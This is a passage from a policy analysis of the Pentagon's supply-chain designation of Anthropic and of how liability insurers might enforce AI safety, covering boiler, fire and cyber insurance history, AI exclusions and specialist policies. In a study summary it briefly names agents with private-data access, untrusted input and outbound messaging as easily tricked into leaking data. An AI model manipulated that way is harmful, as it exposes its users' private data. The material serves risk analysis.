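Commanders have to know before an operation what each system will do. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. The Pentagon and Anthropic had already disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, although Amodei later told officials that Anthropic had no objection. Michael also testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to a restriction, which would be unworkable in combat.

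Testing only partly addresses this concern. The Pentagon can check how a new version responds to realistic requests, but testers can't try every situation. Anthropic itself accepts that models sometimes behave in ways their developers didn't intend.

There is also a democratic argument, that voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but can't remove Anthropic's managers. The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

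These arguments justify the Pentagon choosing another supplier, which Lin also accepted. They extend reasonably well to contractors' military work, since a contractor's system can fail in combat too. They don't justify stopping a defence contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

### The case against the designation

Critics object that the government used a power meant for saboteurs on a company that had stated its terms openly. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. National Law Review notes that the majority's reasoning could cover a software company that can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would also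 be a supply-chain risk.

FASCSA limits exclusions by requiring the Secretary to find that they are necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the second limit looks weak after the majority accepted the "clean break" explanation. The Pentagon could instead have ended its contract with Anthropic and banned Claude only in the contracts where reliability mattered most.

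The treatment of training is the most worrying part for AI safety. Developers train frontier models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with making a biological weapon. Under the majority's definition, that training counts as manipulating the model, just as a restriction on surveillance does. An official would still have to explain why the refusal threatened national security, so ordinary safeguards won't automatically lead to exclusion. But a developer with large defence customers now has a reason to avoid restrictions that officials might dislike, or to be less open about them.

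### Who stopped using Claude

Several federal agencies stopped using Anthropic's models within hours. GSA suspended them on its shared AI platform on 27 February, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The nuclear weapons agency within the Energy Department told its teams to pause work that used the models.

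Lin's order of 26 March suspended the civilian ban after 27 days, and in October GSA announced a new Claude agreement. Officials also remained interested in Anthropic's newest technology. Lin cited press reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, deployed the company's Mythos model in the spring.

Private companies reacted more cautiously. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. MeriTalk reported in April that, after the first court orders, defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

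Amazon and other large cloud providers were still serving Anthropic in June, when Fable 5 was suspended. By then Lin had suspended Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with the company, so this doesn't show what the providers would have done if the government had enforced the ban.

Anthropic told the court that the full set of orders would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. Its total revenue still grew quickly, passing an annualised $47 billion in May, and the D.C. Circuit noted reports that investors valued the company at more than $900 billion. Lin gave later growth little weight because her order had blocked the broadest measures. But the FASCSA designation stayed in force throughout, so the growth suggests that exclusion from Pentagon work did limited damage on its own. A smaller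 developer that depended on defence sales might not have survived it.

### A lever the buyer can push either way

The Pentagon designated Anthropic within four days of the posts, but took almost six years to bring its own cybersecurity certificate into general use. This is partly because certification needs a standard, trained assessors and time for suppliers to adapt, while an official who wants a supplier to remove a restriction doesn't need any of these.

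Competition also favoured the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", though he was judging a competitor's contract. Whether or not he was right, the Pentagon had another supplier, so Anthropic could refuse to let Claude be used for certain purposes but couldn't stop the Pentagon from pursuing them.

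A future defense secretary could use the same ruling to enforce safety standards. If motives don't matter and the test is whether a product might fail unexpectedly, the Pentagon could probably exclude a developer that had weakened its safeguards or skipped testing. Suppliers would then face opposite demands from successive administrations, and retraining a model takes longer than rewriting a contract.

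Congress could make the direction more stable by stating which safeguards a frontier model must have and forbidding agencies from penalising a supplier for keeping them. It might well exempt the armed forces, as the Chicago Convention exempts military aircraft from its certification rules. In that case, the most important protection would be the rule Lin enforced against Hegseth's post, that the military cannot use its contracts to control what companies buy and sell in the civilian market.

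## How insurance policies enforce safety conditions

Unlike a compute provider or a government buyer, a liability insurer agrees to pay the compensation its customer owes to other people. It therefore has a financial interest in the customer's safety, and it can use the insurance contract to demand safer behavior. Scholars have long disagreed about whether insurers make their customers safer in practice, and evidence from earlier technologies supports both sides.

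### The insurer's tools, from application to claim

An insurer's control over a customer starts with underwriting, when the insurer decides whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make the case for insurers as safety regulators. They condensed their argument in an article for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally prefers markets to regulation.

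An applicant for insurance first answers written questions about its operations, precautions and past losses. The insurer may then inspect those operations. Before covering a landfill against pollution claims, for example, it may send engineers to examine how the owner built the site and how it disposes of waste. The engineers can also tell the owner what to fix.

Insurers can also charge careful customers less. American car insurers gave discounts, often of 20 per cent, to drivers who fitted Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars. A discount leaves the choice to the customer, who will take the precaution if it costs less than it saves.

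The insurer can also set a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays before cover begins. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, law professors who doubt that insurers regulate well, argue that a deductible is just a gap in the insurance, so insurers deserve no credit for the care it encourages. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout replies that even a small deductible can have a disproportionately large effect on behaviour. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that would gain from wider use of AI insurance.

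An insurer can make a precaution a condition of cover rather than leave it to the customer's choice. Cyber insurers now commonly require multi-factor authentication, which asks users for proof of identity in addition to a password. The insurer can instead write an exclusion, which removes a kind of loss from the policy. A developer whose policy excluded harm from untested models could still release one, but would have to pay for any damage itself.

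Commercial policies usually last a year, so the insurer can review a customer's record and refuse to renew. That threat is serious only when the customer can't do without insurance. Most American states require drivers to carry liability insurance, and mortgage lenders generally won't lend on an uninsured house. A frontier AI developer can keep operating without a policy unless a law or contract requires one.

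The last tool is rescission, which lets an insurer treat a policy as if it had never existed, even after a loss. Checking every application thoroughly would cost too much, so insurers accept most answers as true and investigate the few customers who later make a claim. An insurer can rescind a policy if it finds that the customer gave a false answer on something important and that the insurer relied on that answer in issuing or pricing the policy. In July 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to rescind a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, but after a ransomware attack Travelers found that the company used it only for its firewall. The company agreed to the rescission the following month.

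Rescission gives applicants a strong reason to tell the truth and costs the insurer little. An insurer could abuse it by asking vague questions that almost anyone might answer wrongly, although courts can penalise insurers that act in bad faith. When an insurer rescinds a liability policy, the people the customer harmed may also lose their best source of compensation because the customer lied.

### What goes into a premium

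The basic formula for a premium is:

Premium = (probability of a loss × size of the loss) + loading

The loading covers the insurer's costs and profit, and the risk that its estimates are wrong. It tends to be larger for a new technology, because the insurer needs more capital in reserve when it can't predict its losses well.

Suppose a developer faces a 2 per cent chance each year of owing $500 million for harm to other people. Its policy has a $50 million deductible, so the insurer would pay the other $450 million. The insurer adds a loading equal to a third of its expected loss:

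- Insurer's expected loss: 2 per cent × $450 million = $9 million
- Loading: $9 million ÷ 3 = $3 million
- Premium: $12 million
- Developer's expected loss under the deductible: 2 per cent × $50 million = $1 million

The risk therefore costs the developer $13 million a year. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year would reduce the chance of the loss to 1.5 per cent. This would lower the expected loss under the deductible to $750,000 and, if the insurer recognises the improvement, the premium to $9 million. The developer would then save $3.25 million a year before paying for the safeguard, so it should buy it. A less effective safeguard at the same price would be worth buying only if it reduced the chance of the loss below about 1.7 per cent.

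The same safeguard is a bad purchase in other circumstances:

| The developer's position | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Insured, and the premium reflects the safeguard | $3.25 million | Yes |
| Insured, but the insurer can't tell whether the safeguard is in place | $0.25 million | No |
| Uninsured, and able to pay the full $500 million | $2.5 million | Yes |
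| Uninsured, and bankrupt after paying $300 million | $1.5 million | No |
| Uninsured, and confident that no court would hold it liable | Nothing | No |

The second row shows moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take less care because someone else will pay. A company whose insurer can't see what it is doing takes less care than a solvent company with no insurance. The fourth row shows what lawyers call being judgment-proof, or having too little money to pay what a court might award. An attentive insurer would improve matters here, but the developer would be unlikely to buy the policy, because it expects to lose $6 million a year without insurance (2 per cent of $300 million) and being insured costs it $13 million. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory.

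### Why liability has to come first

In the last row of the table, the developer doesn't expect to pay for harm, so it has no financial reason to prevent it or insure against it. As Trout points out, liability law therefore limits what liability insurers can regulate. Deliberate wrongdoing is also outside their reach, because a company generally can't insure itself against it.

In mid-nineteenth-century Britain, steam boilers were exploding more and more often. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, counts 104 recorded explosions in the 1840s, with 209 deaths, and 483 in the 1860s, with 710 deaths. Until the 1880s, the only official investigation was a coroner's inquest, held only when someone had died. The jurors seldom understood boilers and nearly always returned a verdict of accidental death. The engineer William Fairbairn complained that factory owners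 often took such a verdict as permission to keep neglecting their boilers.

Boiler insurers had an interest in changing this. According to Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, they pressed legislators to hold owners responsible and drew attention to the injustice that injured workers suffered. France had government inspectors instead. After an explosion, the inspectors often blamed the workers, because a poorly maintained boiler would have reflected badly on their own supervision.

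In the 1910s, many American states introduced workers' compensation, which required employers to pay for workplace injuries without anyone having to prove fault. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). Machinery and working practices also improved, so insurers were not responsible for the whole fall. There is stronger evidence for the effect of experience rating, in which an employer's premium depends on its own accident record. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite research finding that this made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

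A more recent study, published by the economist Judson Boomhower in 2019, isolates the effect of making companies cover their liabilities. It examined a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to carry a form of insurance against environmental damage. Some small producers with poor environmental records left the industry, and environmental outcomes improved. The study is good evidence that such a requirement can reduce harm from companies that would otherwise escape liability through bankruptcy. Part of the improvement came from driving out the worst operators rather than making them more careful.

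### Boiler insurers

In the 1850s, boilers in the United States exploded at a rate of almost one every four days, according to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB). A group of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, founded the company in June 1866 to sell insurance and inspection together. Inspection would make boilers safer, and insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection and inspectors a reason to do it well.

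In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, Fitch explained around 1916 that boiler insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection. His premium formula therefore started with the cost of inspection, then added expected losses and the loading. In 1915, inspectors found 178,992 defects, of which 22,077 were dangerous. The defects included 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge.

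These figures show that inspectors found faults that could have killed people, but they don't show how many explosions the inspectors prevented. Fitch maintained that inspection reduced insurers' losses. This is plausible, but he worked in the business and didn't compare insured boilers with uninsured ones. His paper also includes an example that weakens the case for insurers, because it suggests that government inspectors could have done the same job. Railway locomotives had a very bad accident record and mostly no boiler insurance, and their explosions became noticeably less frequent soon after a federal agency took over approval of their design and inspection.

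Britain allows a closer comparison because boilers there were inspected both with and without insurance. Fairbairn and other industrialists founded the Manchester Steam Users Association in the mid-1850s. It sent an engineer to each member's boilers five times a year but paid nothing after an explosion, because Fairbairn feared the promise of compensation would make owners careless. In 1859 its chief engineer left to help start a company that offered insurance. By 1865 that company was covering more than 10,000 boilers, while the association never had 2,000 under inspection in the 1860s. By the 1880s insurers covered about half of Britain's roughly 100,000 boilers.

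So insurance led far more owners to let an inspector in, but its effect on explosions is harder to measure. Recorded explosions nearly doubled between the 1850s and the 1860s, as boiler insurance was spreading, but industry was also adding boilers and officials were keeping better records. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a study of American steamboats, finds that an 1852 safety law sharply reduced explosions at first, but that boilers had been getting safer per passenger-mile from the beginning. A fall in explosions after an insurer or a government steps in may be partly due to an earlier trend.

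### Fire insurers and product testing

A householder who builds in brick also protects the neighbours from fire, but they don't share the cost. An insurer that covers most of the street has a reason to help pay for that protection, because it would also have to pay if the neighbours' houses burned. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist give the example of the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer founded by Benjamin Franklin in 1752 and owned by its policyholders. It encouraged building in brick, spread advice on preventing fires and improved firefighters' equipment.

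Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the certifier that fire insurers backed, extended this approach from buildings to products by studying the fire hazards of electricity and writing standards for equipment. An individual insurer could not easily have tested every lamp and cable in its customers' buildings, but once UL had certified a product, every insurer could rely on the result. Builders, courts and lawmakers also adopted many fire codes that insurers had developed. As with boilers, insurers clearly contributed to the improvement in safety, but nobody has cleanly separated their share from the effects of the better water supplies and professional fire brigades that cities also gained.

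Car insurers copied the model in 1959, when they set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The institute rates how well cars protect people in a crash, and insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout and colleagues say this work contributed to a 90 per cent fall in American road deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Much of that fall must have other causes, such as better roads, seat belts and medical care.

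In one of the few careful studies of car insurance, published in 2004, the economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared American states over nearly three decades. They found that traffic deaths rose as more drivers took out insurance, which is strong evidence of moral hazard. Car insurers may have made vehicles safer through joint research while also making individual drivers a little less careful, since insurers could seldom see how a customer drove. Some insurers now record driving with devices in the car.

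### Cyber insurers

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is the closest of these cases to AI because the risk changes constantly. For years insurers relied on long annual questionnaires. A company's answers could be out of date within weeks, and the person completing the form didn't always know the correct answers. In 2021, Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham found that new data and AI tools had so far changed insurers' behaviour very little and were "largely symbolic".

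Trout describes how insurers have since begun scanning customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, partly through agreements with large cloud providers that already hold much of the information. They have also broadly agreed on a few safeguards that customers must have, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of attack.

Trout notes that cyber insurance has become profitable, with claims well under control relative to premiums. Profits alone don't show that customers suffer fewer attacks, because an insurer can also improve its results by raising prices, covering less or turning away risky customers. Trout accepts that simple indicators such as a company's size and industry may be enough to price an insurer's policies as a whole. A premium based only on those indicators would rise as a company grew, which might limit how much risky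 activity it took on, but it would not reward better security.

Some of the insurers' practices may have made attacks worse. When an insurer reimburses a ransom, the money can fund the next attack, and more attacks lead more companies to buy insurance. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that insurers can profit from this cycle and may have an incentive to let risks grow. Other scholars dispute that insurers deliberately let risks grow.

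The lawyers that insurers provide after a breach are a better-documented problem. They may stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written report could become evidence of negligence in court. This reduces what the insurer is likely to pay but leaves the customer less able to fix the weakness. Laws that force companies to disclose breaches have made hiding them less useful. An AI developer's insurer would have the same incentive to withhold findings after a serious failure, when other developers would most need to know what went wrong.

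### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers have better information about risk than courts and agencies, and stronger incentives to set good safety rules. An insurer sees the losses of thousands of customers, while a court sees one accident at a time and an agency inspects only a small sample of companies. An insurer also loses money when it misjudges a risk, whereas an official who sets a bad rule does not. Competition pushes insurers to find cheap precautions, because an insurer that requires them can charge less and win customers. Insurers also turn vague legal duties such as "due care" into specific instructions, such as which guard a factory should fit on which machine.

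Abraham and Schwarcz challenged this view, which they call the "regulation thesis", in 2022. They accept that insurers limit moral hazard, but say this only reduces a risk that insurance itself creates. If a policy makes a company 20 per cent more careless and the insurer's inspections undo only 15 percentage points of that increase, the public is still worse off. To count as regulation, insurance would have to make the company safer than it would have been uninsured. They argue that insurers seldom achieve this, and that lawmakers who expect it may put off regulations that would work better.

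Research on other kinds of insurance supports their doubts. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found that insurers covering company directors against shareholder lawsuits often did little to prevent misconduct. Talesh found that insurers covering discrimination claims mainly coached employers on how to avoid being sued, which an employer can do without treating employees fairly.

The historical cases support Abraham and Schwarcz on what insurers usually do and Ben-Shahar and Logue on what insurers can do. Boiler and fire insurers clearly did more than limit the carelessness that insurance had caused, since they built systems of inspection and testing that hardly existed before. But the evidence for these successes is mainly descriptions of what insurers did, while the evidence from car insurance includes a measured increase in deaths. The best-measured success, in Texas, depended on a government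 requiring companies to provide for their liabilities. For years cyber insurers behaved much as the sceptics would predict, and their recent improvement has not yet been well tested.

### Trout's conditions for insurers to reduce harm

Trout tries to explain why insurers succeed in some industries and fail in others. Insurance can reduce harm overall only if companies were already taking too little care, for example because they could escape a large claim through bankruptcy or because their competitors would benefit from their safety research. Companies usually have more room to improve when the victims are strangers, as with an oil spill or a boiler explosion that destroys a neighboring school, than when a product hurts its own buyers, who can buy from another company.

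Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that coverage creates. This is easier with large commercial customers, because a single inspection can prevent a big loss and they have records worth examining. Inspecting every small shop or household would cost more than it saved. Insurers also work harder to prevent losses when a policy could pay out a very large sum, because they can't safely wait for a few disasters and then adjust their prices.

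How well insurers understand the risk also matters. Even without a long history of losses, they can model how a hurricane would damage a building or how a disease would spread. Trout concludes from past catastrophes, including nuclear accidents, that insurers can generally price a danger they have identified even when its probability is uncertain, but struggle with dangers nobody has thought of. Boiler inspectors had an advantage because metal usually corroded in familiar ways. In cyber insurance, last year's claims are a poor guide to future losses because attackers change their methods once defences improve.

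When liability is clear because a company must pay for an accident regardless of fault, the insurer's best way to save money is to prevent the accident. If the victim must prove negligence, the insurer may save more by spending on legal defence than on safety. Trout therefore favours liability without fault, which workers' compensation already uses, where lawmakers want insurers to act as regulators.

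Competition may push insurers to find better safeguards, but it may also tempt them to underprice risks and be lenient with customers they fear losing. Classification societies face a similar temptation when they compete for shipowners' business. Competition also allows free riding. If one insurer spends $10 million finding out which safeguards work, its rivals can copy its requirements for nothing and charge less, so each has a reason to wait for another to do the research.

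Insurers can avoid this by sharing the cost of research, as they did with UL and the car-safety institute. Trout points out that a few large car insurers with most of the market could organise joint research far more easily than millions of drivers could. A mutual insurer, such as a P&I club, has a further advantage because its policyholders keep the savings when losses fall. A single specialist insurer would capture nearly all the benefit of its own research, but it would have less reason to keep prices down, and its customers could not switch to another insurer if it made an unreasonable demand.

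Hartford Steam Boiler had no American competitor in boiler insurance for its first 17 years, so it could develop its standards without a rival copying them. The system survived after competitors entered the market. By about 1916, 13 companies were selling boiler insurance in the United States, and inspection was still their largest single expense, although premium rates had fallen considerably as a share of the sum insured.

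## What AI insurance covers and which losses it cannot carry

Most of the insurance that businesses have against AI mistakes comes from general policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call silent cover. In March 2026, silent cover made up more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), led the work, and his co-authors include staff from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

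Silent cover does little for safety, because an insurer that never asked about AI hasn't charged for the risk or required any precautions. Customers also can't be sure the insurer will pay. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against claims that it had negligently designed addictive social media. The policies had left that question open, and a business with silent AI cover may face a similar dispute.

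### The generative AI exclusions

Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. Since 1 January 2026 they have been able to add the office's generative AI exclusions to commercial general liability policies, the basic cover for injuries, property damage and wrongs such as defamation. The broadest form, CG 40 47, excludes all three kinds of harm when they arise out of generative AI. CG 40 48 leaves injury and property damage covered, and CG 35 08 is for separate product liability policies. In July, Verisk confirmed it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

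Some insurers have written their own AI exclusions. W. R. Berkley's version excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because the person suing it alleged that it used AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

More than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of requests by April 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. These figures overstate the loss of cover, because approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

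Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, argues that losing cover would push companies towards better safety standards. It might, but a blanket exclusion treats carefully tested and untested systems alike, so companies have a financial reason to test only if another insurer will sell them cover in return.

### Policies written for AI

A small group of insurers and specialist agencies now sells that cover:

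| Seller | What the policy pays for | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, since 2018 | A model performing worse than the seller guaranteed | Insurer and customer agree a target, such as an error rate |
| AXA XL, since October 2024 | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU AI Act | An addition to cyber insurance, for companies developing or deploying their own generative models |
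| Armilla, since April 2025 | False answers, poor performance and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC, since 2025 | Failures of AI agents, including false answers and data leaks | Up to $50 million, for agents certified to AIUC's standard |
| Coalition, since December 2025 | The cost of responding to a deepfake | Whether the customer recovers money it sent to a fraudster depends on other policies |
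| Testudo, since January 2026 | Lawsuits over generative AI | For medium-sized and large companies using generative AI |

Trout and colleagues estimate that the highest limits are a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest business users will need. AXA XL's policy also excludes companies that only use someone else's service, such as ChatGPT. This exclusion makes commercial sense because an insurer can inspect a customer's own model more easily than a rented one, but it leaves out most small businesses.

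### What AIUC-1 certifies

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025, basing its audits, certificates and insurance on the AIUC-1 standard (Fortune, 2025). The standard covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents in business use. To reduce false answers, for example, it prescribes filters that check an agent's statements against source material, and citations that users can follow. The agent must also reach a set score in quarterly third-party tests. Audit firms such as Schellman, which Desai runs, check the company's controls.

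A company that passes gets a certificate to show its customers and can apply for AIUC's insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards and find that only AIUC-1 sets minimum test scores. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, doesn't mention false answers. The researchers disclose that AIUC employs three of them, including Trout. A bank could use AIUC-1 to choose a customer-service agent. But the standard has no controls for the company that trained the underlying model, so a compute provider couldn't use it to decide whether a frontier model was safe to run.

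AIUC also wrote the standard that its customers must meet, and it earns more if more of them pass. Insurance should counter the temptation to set a lenient standard, because leniency leads to more claims. However, AIUC is a managing general agent, a firm that sells and manages policies on behalf of insurers. Those insurers normally bear most of the losses, so they have a stronger reason than AIUC to insist on strict tests.

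### The study of 55 threats and 26 products

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to map which AI losses the market covers. In May 2026 they compared 55 threats, mostly from public catalogues that security specialists maintain, with 26 insurance products. Fourteen of the products were new AI policies or additions to existing ones, six were older types of insurance, and six were exclusions.

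Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, with AI models helping to find and check sources. They found no public position, or no connection between the threat and the product, in 969. Of the other 461, they coded 53 per cent as expressly covered, 28 per cent as silent and 20 per cent as excluded. They then sorted the threats into four tiers:

- **Expressly insured.** Several insurers name these losses, which include false answers, copyright infringement and a model's gradual loss of accuracy.
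- **Silent.** An older policy might pay, depending on its wording. One example is harm from AI tools that employees use without permission.
- **Excluded.** Some insurers refuse these losses, although others may sell cover for them.
- **Outside conventional insurance.** This tier holds three unrelated problems. One is an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send messages out, which makes it easy to trick into leaking data. Another is a company that deliberately exaggerates its use of AI. The last is a fault in one model that harms many companies at once.

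Leung and colleagues recommend redesigning the agent before insuring it and note that insurers have never covered deliberate deception. They regard only the shared fault as a new problem for insurance. None of the 26 products covers its combined effect across many customers.

Leung and colleagues call the 53 per cent an upper bound, so it doesn't show that insurers would pay most AI claims. The coders relied largely on marketing material and public filings, not signed contracts. The choice of products also raises the figure, since more than half of them were AI policies. And each combination counts equally, however many customers the policy has.

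A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly reported incidents. Seven policies expressly covered gradual loss of accuracy, which had no recorded incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. A slow decline in accuracy may not be reported publicly, but insurers also seem to have started with losses they can define and measure.

### The developers' own insurance

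Little is public about how frontier developers insure themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon. That is a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can organise a developer's savings and buy further cover from outside insurers, but its money still belongs to the developer, so it adds no independent judgement of the risk.

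Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that paid $1 million and then lost a $20 million lawsuit over the model's advice could recover at most $1 million from OpenAI. Copyright claims are an exception, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to cover customers against them.

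The cap doesn't bind third parties, who can still sue the developer. But to recover their losses, they would have to prove their case, and the developer would need enough money to pay. Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said the insurance industry doesn't yet have enough capacity to cover developers of frontier models.

### Little history and a moving target

Insurers set prices mainly from past claims, but AI claims are few and vary widely in size. Air Canada had to pay a customer 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy, while Anthropic's settlement was more than a million times larger. Insurers can learn almost nothing about the next claim from the average of such cases.

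The record also goes out of date quickly, because the length of task that AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months. Trout and colleagues cite an AIUC analysis in which reported incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350 per cent a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 per cent over the two years. They caution that the data is noisy, and they think the worst incidents are becoming more serious. If so, an insurer could lose more money even while receiving fewer claims per customer.

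The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate the most capable models because access was restricted and public tests were outdated.

Nuclear insurers in the 1970s had only a short record to work from. They put the chance of a serious reactor incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while a government report of the time put it at one in 20,000. A later study found the insurers' estimate was roughly right. But the insurers had engineers who could inspect the plants, and reactors changed far more slowly than AI models do.

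### One fault, many customers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80 per cent of the models that businesses build on. An insurer may have thousands of customers in different industries who all depend on the same developer.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $10 million each, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing the full amount. Expected claims are:

1,000 × 1 per cent × $10 million = $100 million a year

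If the insurer adds a loading of one third, it collects about $133 million in premiums. Its position then depends on how the losses arrive:

| Cause of the losses | What a bad year looks like | Cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate faults at each business | About 19 claims, once in 200 years | $190 million |
| One model that all 1,000 use | 1,000 claims, once in 100 years | $10 billion |
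| Three models, each with a third of the customers | About 333 claims, roughly three years in 100 | $3.3 billion |

Expected claims are $100 million in every row, but $10 billion in claims would equal 75 years of premiums. European rules broadly require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a one-in-200-year loss. In this example, the shared model raises the required capital more than fiftyfold. Spreading customers across three models reduces the requirement, but not nearly enough.

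The example pessimistically assumes that a fault costs every customer the full $10 million. Many businesses also keep a second developer's model ready as a backup. This protects them if the first model stops working, but it helps less if that model keeps running and gives thousands of companies the same wrong answer before anyone notices.

For now, insurers set low coverage limits and exclude losses that start with the model's developer. To apply such an exclusion, they must prove that the model, rather than the customer's settings, caused the loss, which is often impossible without detailed logs. The exclusion also removes the insurer's reason to care how safe the model is.

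### Losses larger than anyone can pay

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion, and almost none for anything larger, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Weil points out that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

A disaster could bankrupt even a highly valued developer before it had paid the victims. Most of the developer's value is investors' expectation of future profit, which would shrink just as the claims arrived.

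### The plan to build a larger market

Trout and colleagues, whose report the research organisation GovAI also published, believe insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars in AI cover by 2030. Their plan has eight parts:

1. Insurers pool data on incidents, and governments require companies to disclose severe ones.
2. Insurers and risk modellers study how one failure could spread, including between AI agents.
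3. Standards bodies write detailed requirements that auditors can check.
4. Insurers agree on clear wording for what they cover and exclude.
5. Insurers test customers' systems before covering them, instead of relying on questionnaires.
6. Premiums reflect test results, safeguards and how much a customer uses AI.
7. Insurers keep monitoring customers during the policy, with data from cloud companies and model developers.
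8. Insurers investigate each serious claim and use the findings to improve the standards.

Standards, claims investigations and insurance pricing depend on one another. For example, a standard that requires good logs lets insurers work out what caused a claim, and the findings then help improve both prices and the standard.

Competition is the main obstacle to sharing data among insurers. An insurer with unusually good data can choose the safest customers, so it has little reason to share. American antitrust law generally allows insurers to pool claims data, yet large cyber insurers didn't form their own data-sharing venture until 2021. Trout and colleagues argue that AI data goes out of date within months, so insurers gain less by keeping it to themselves.

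Josephine Wolff and Daniel Schwarcz, who is sceptical of regulation by insurance, found in a 2025 study that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. They want regulators to make incident reporting compulsory rather than wait for insurers to collect the data. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will develop as it did for cyber risks.

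Abraham and Sharkey may be right about ordinary business losses, but their argument is weaker for frontier developers. The eight-part plan is mostly about businesses that build on frontier models. For the largest risks, Trout and colleagues suggest separate tools, such as a mutual insurer for developers.

### Compulsory insurance for developers

Under Weil's proposal for compulsory liability insurance, the government would set the minimum cover that frontier developers must carry and check that insurers were solvent. Insurers would assess the models, using evidence such as training compute, safety evaluations and how widely the developer planned to release them. They would charge more for a model they couldn't assess, which would reward developers for being open. A developer that couldn't afford the premium would have to change its plans, which Weil considers a sign that the system is working.

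Weil says this wouldn't require the government to have expert knowledge of which models are safe. But to choose the minimum, officials would have to judge how much harm a model could do. If they set it at $300 million, OpenAI might already comply. If they set it at $20 billion, there might be no insurer willing to sell the policy, and the rule would amount to a ban. A requirement that started near what the market can supply and rose on a published schedule would avoid both problems, although it would leave large losses uncovered for years.

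Insurers would also gain the power to stop a developer from operating, so Weil's scheme would need an appeal process and more than one willing insurer. For extreme catastrophes, the money an insurer stands to lose is too weak an incentive, so Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. He also favours punitive damages against developers that narrowly avoid a disaster.

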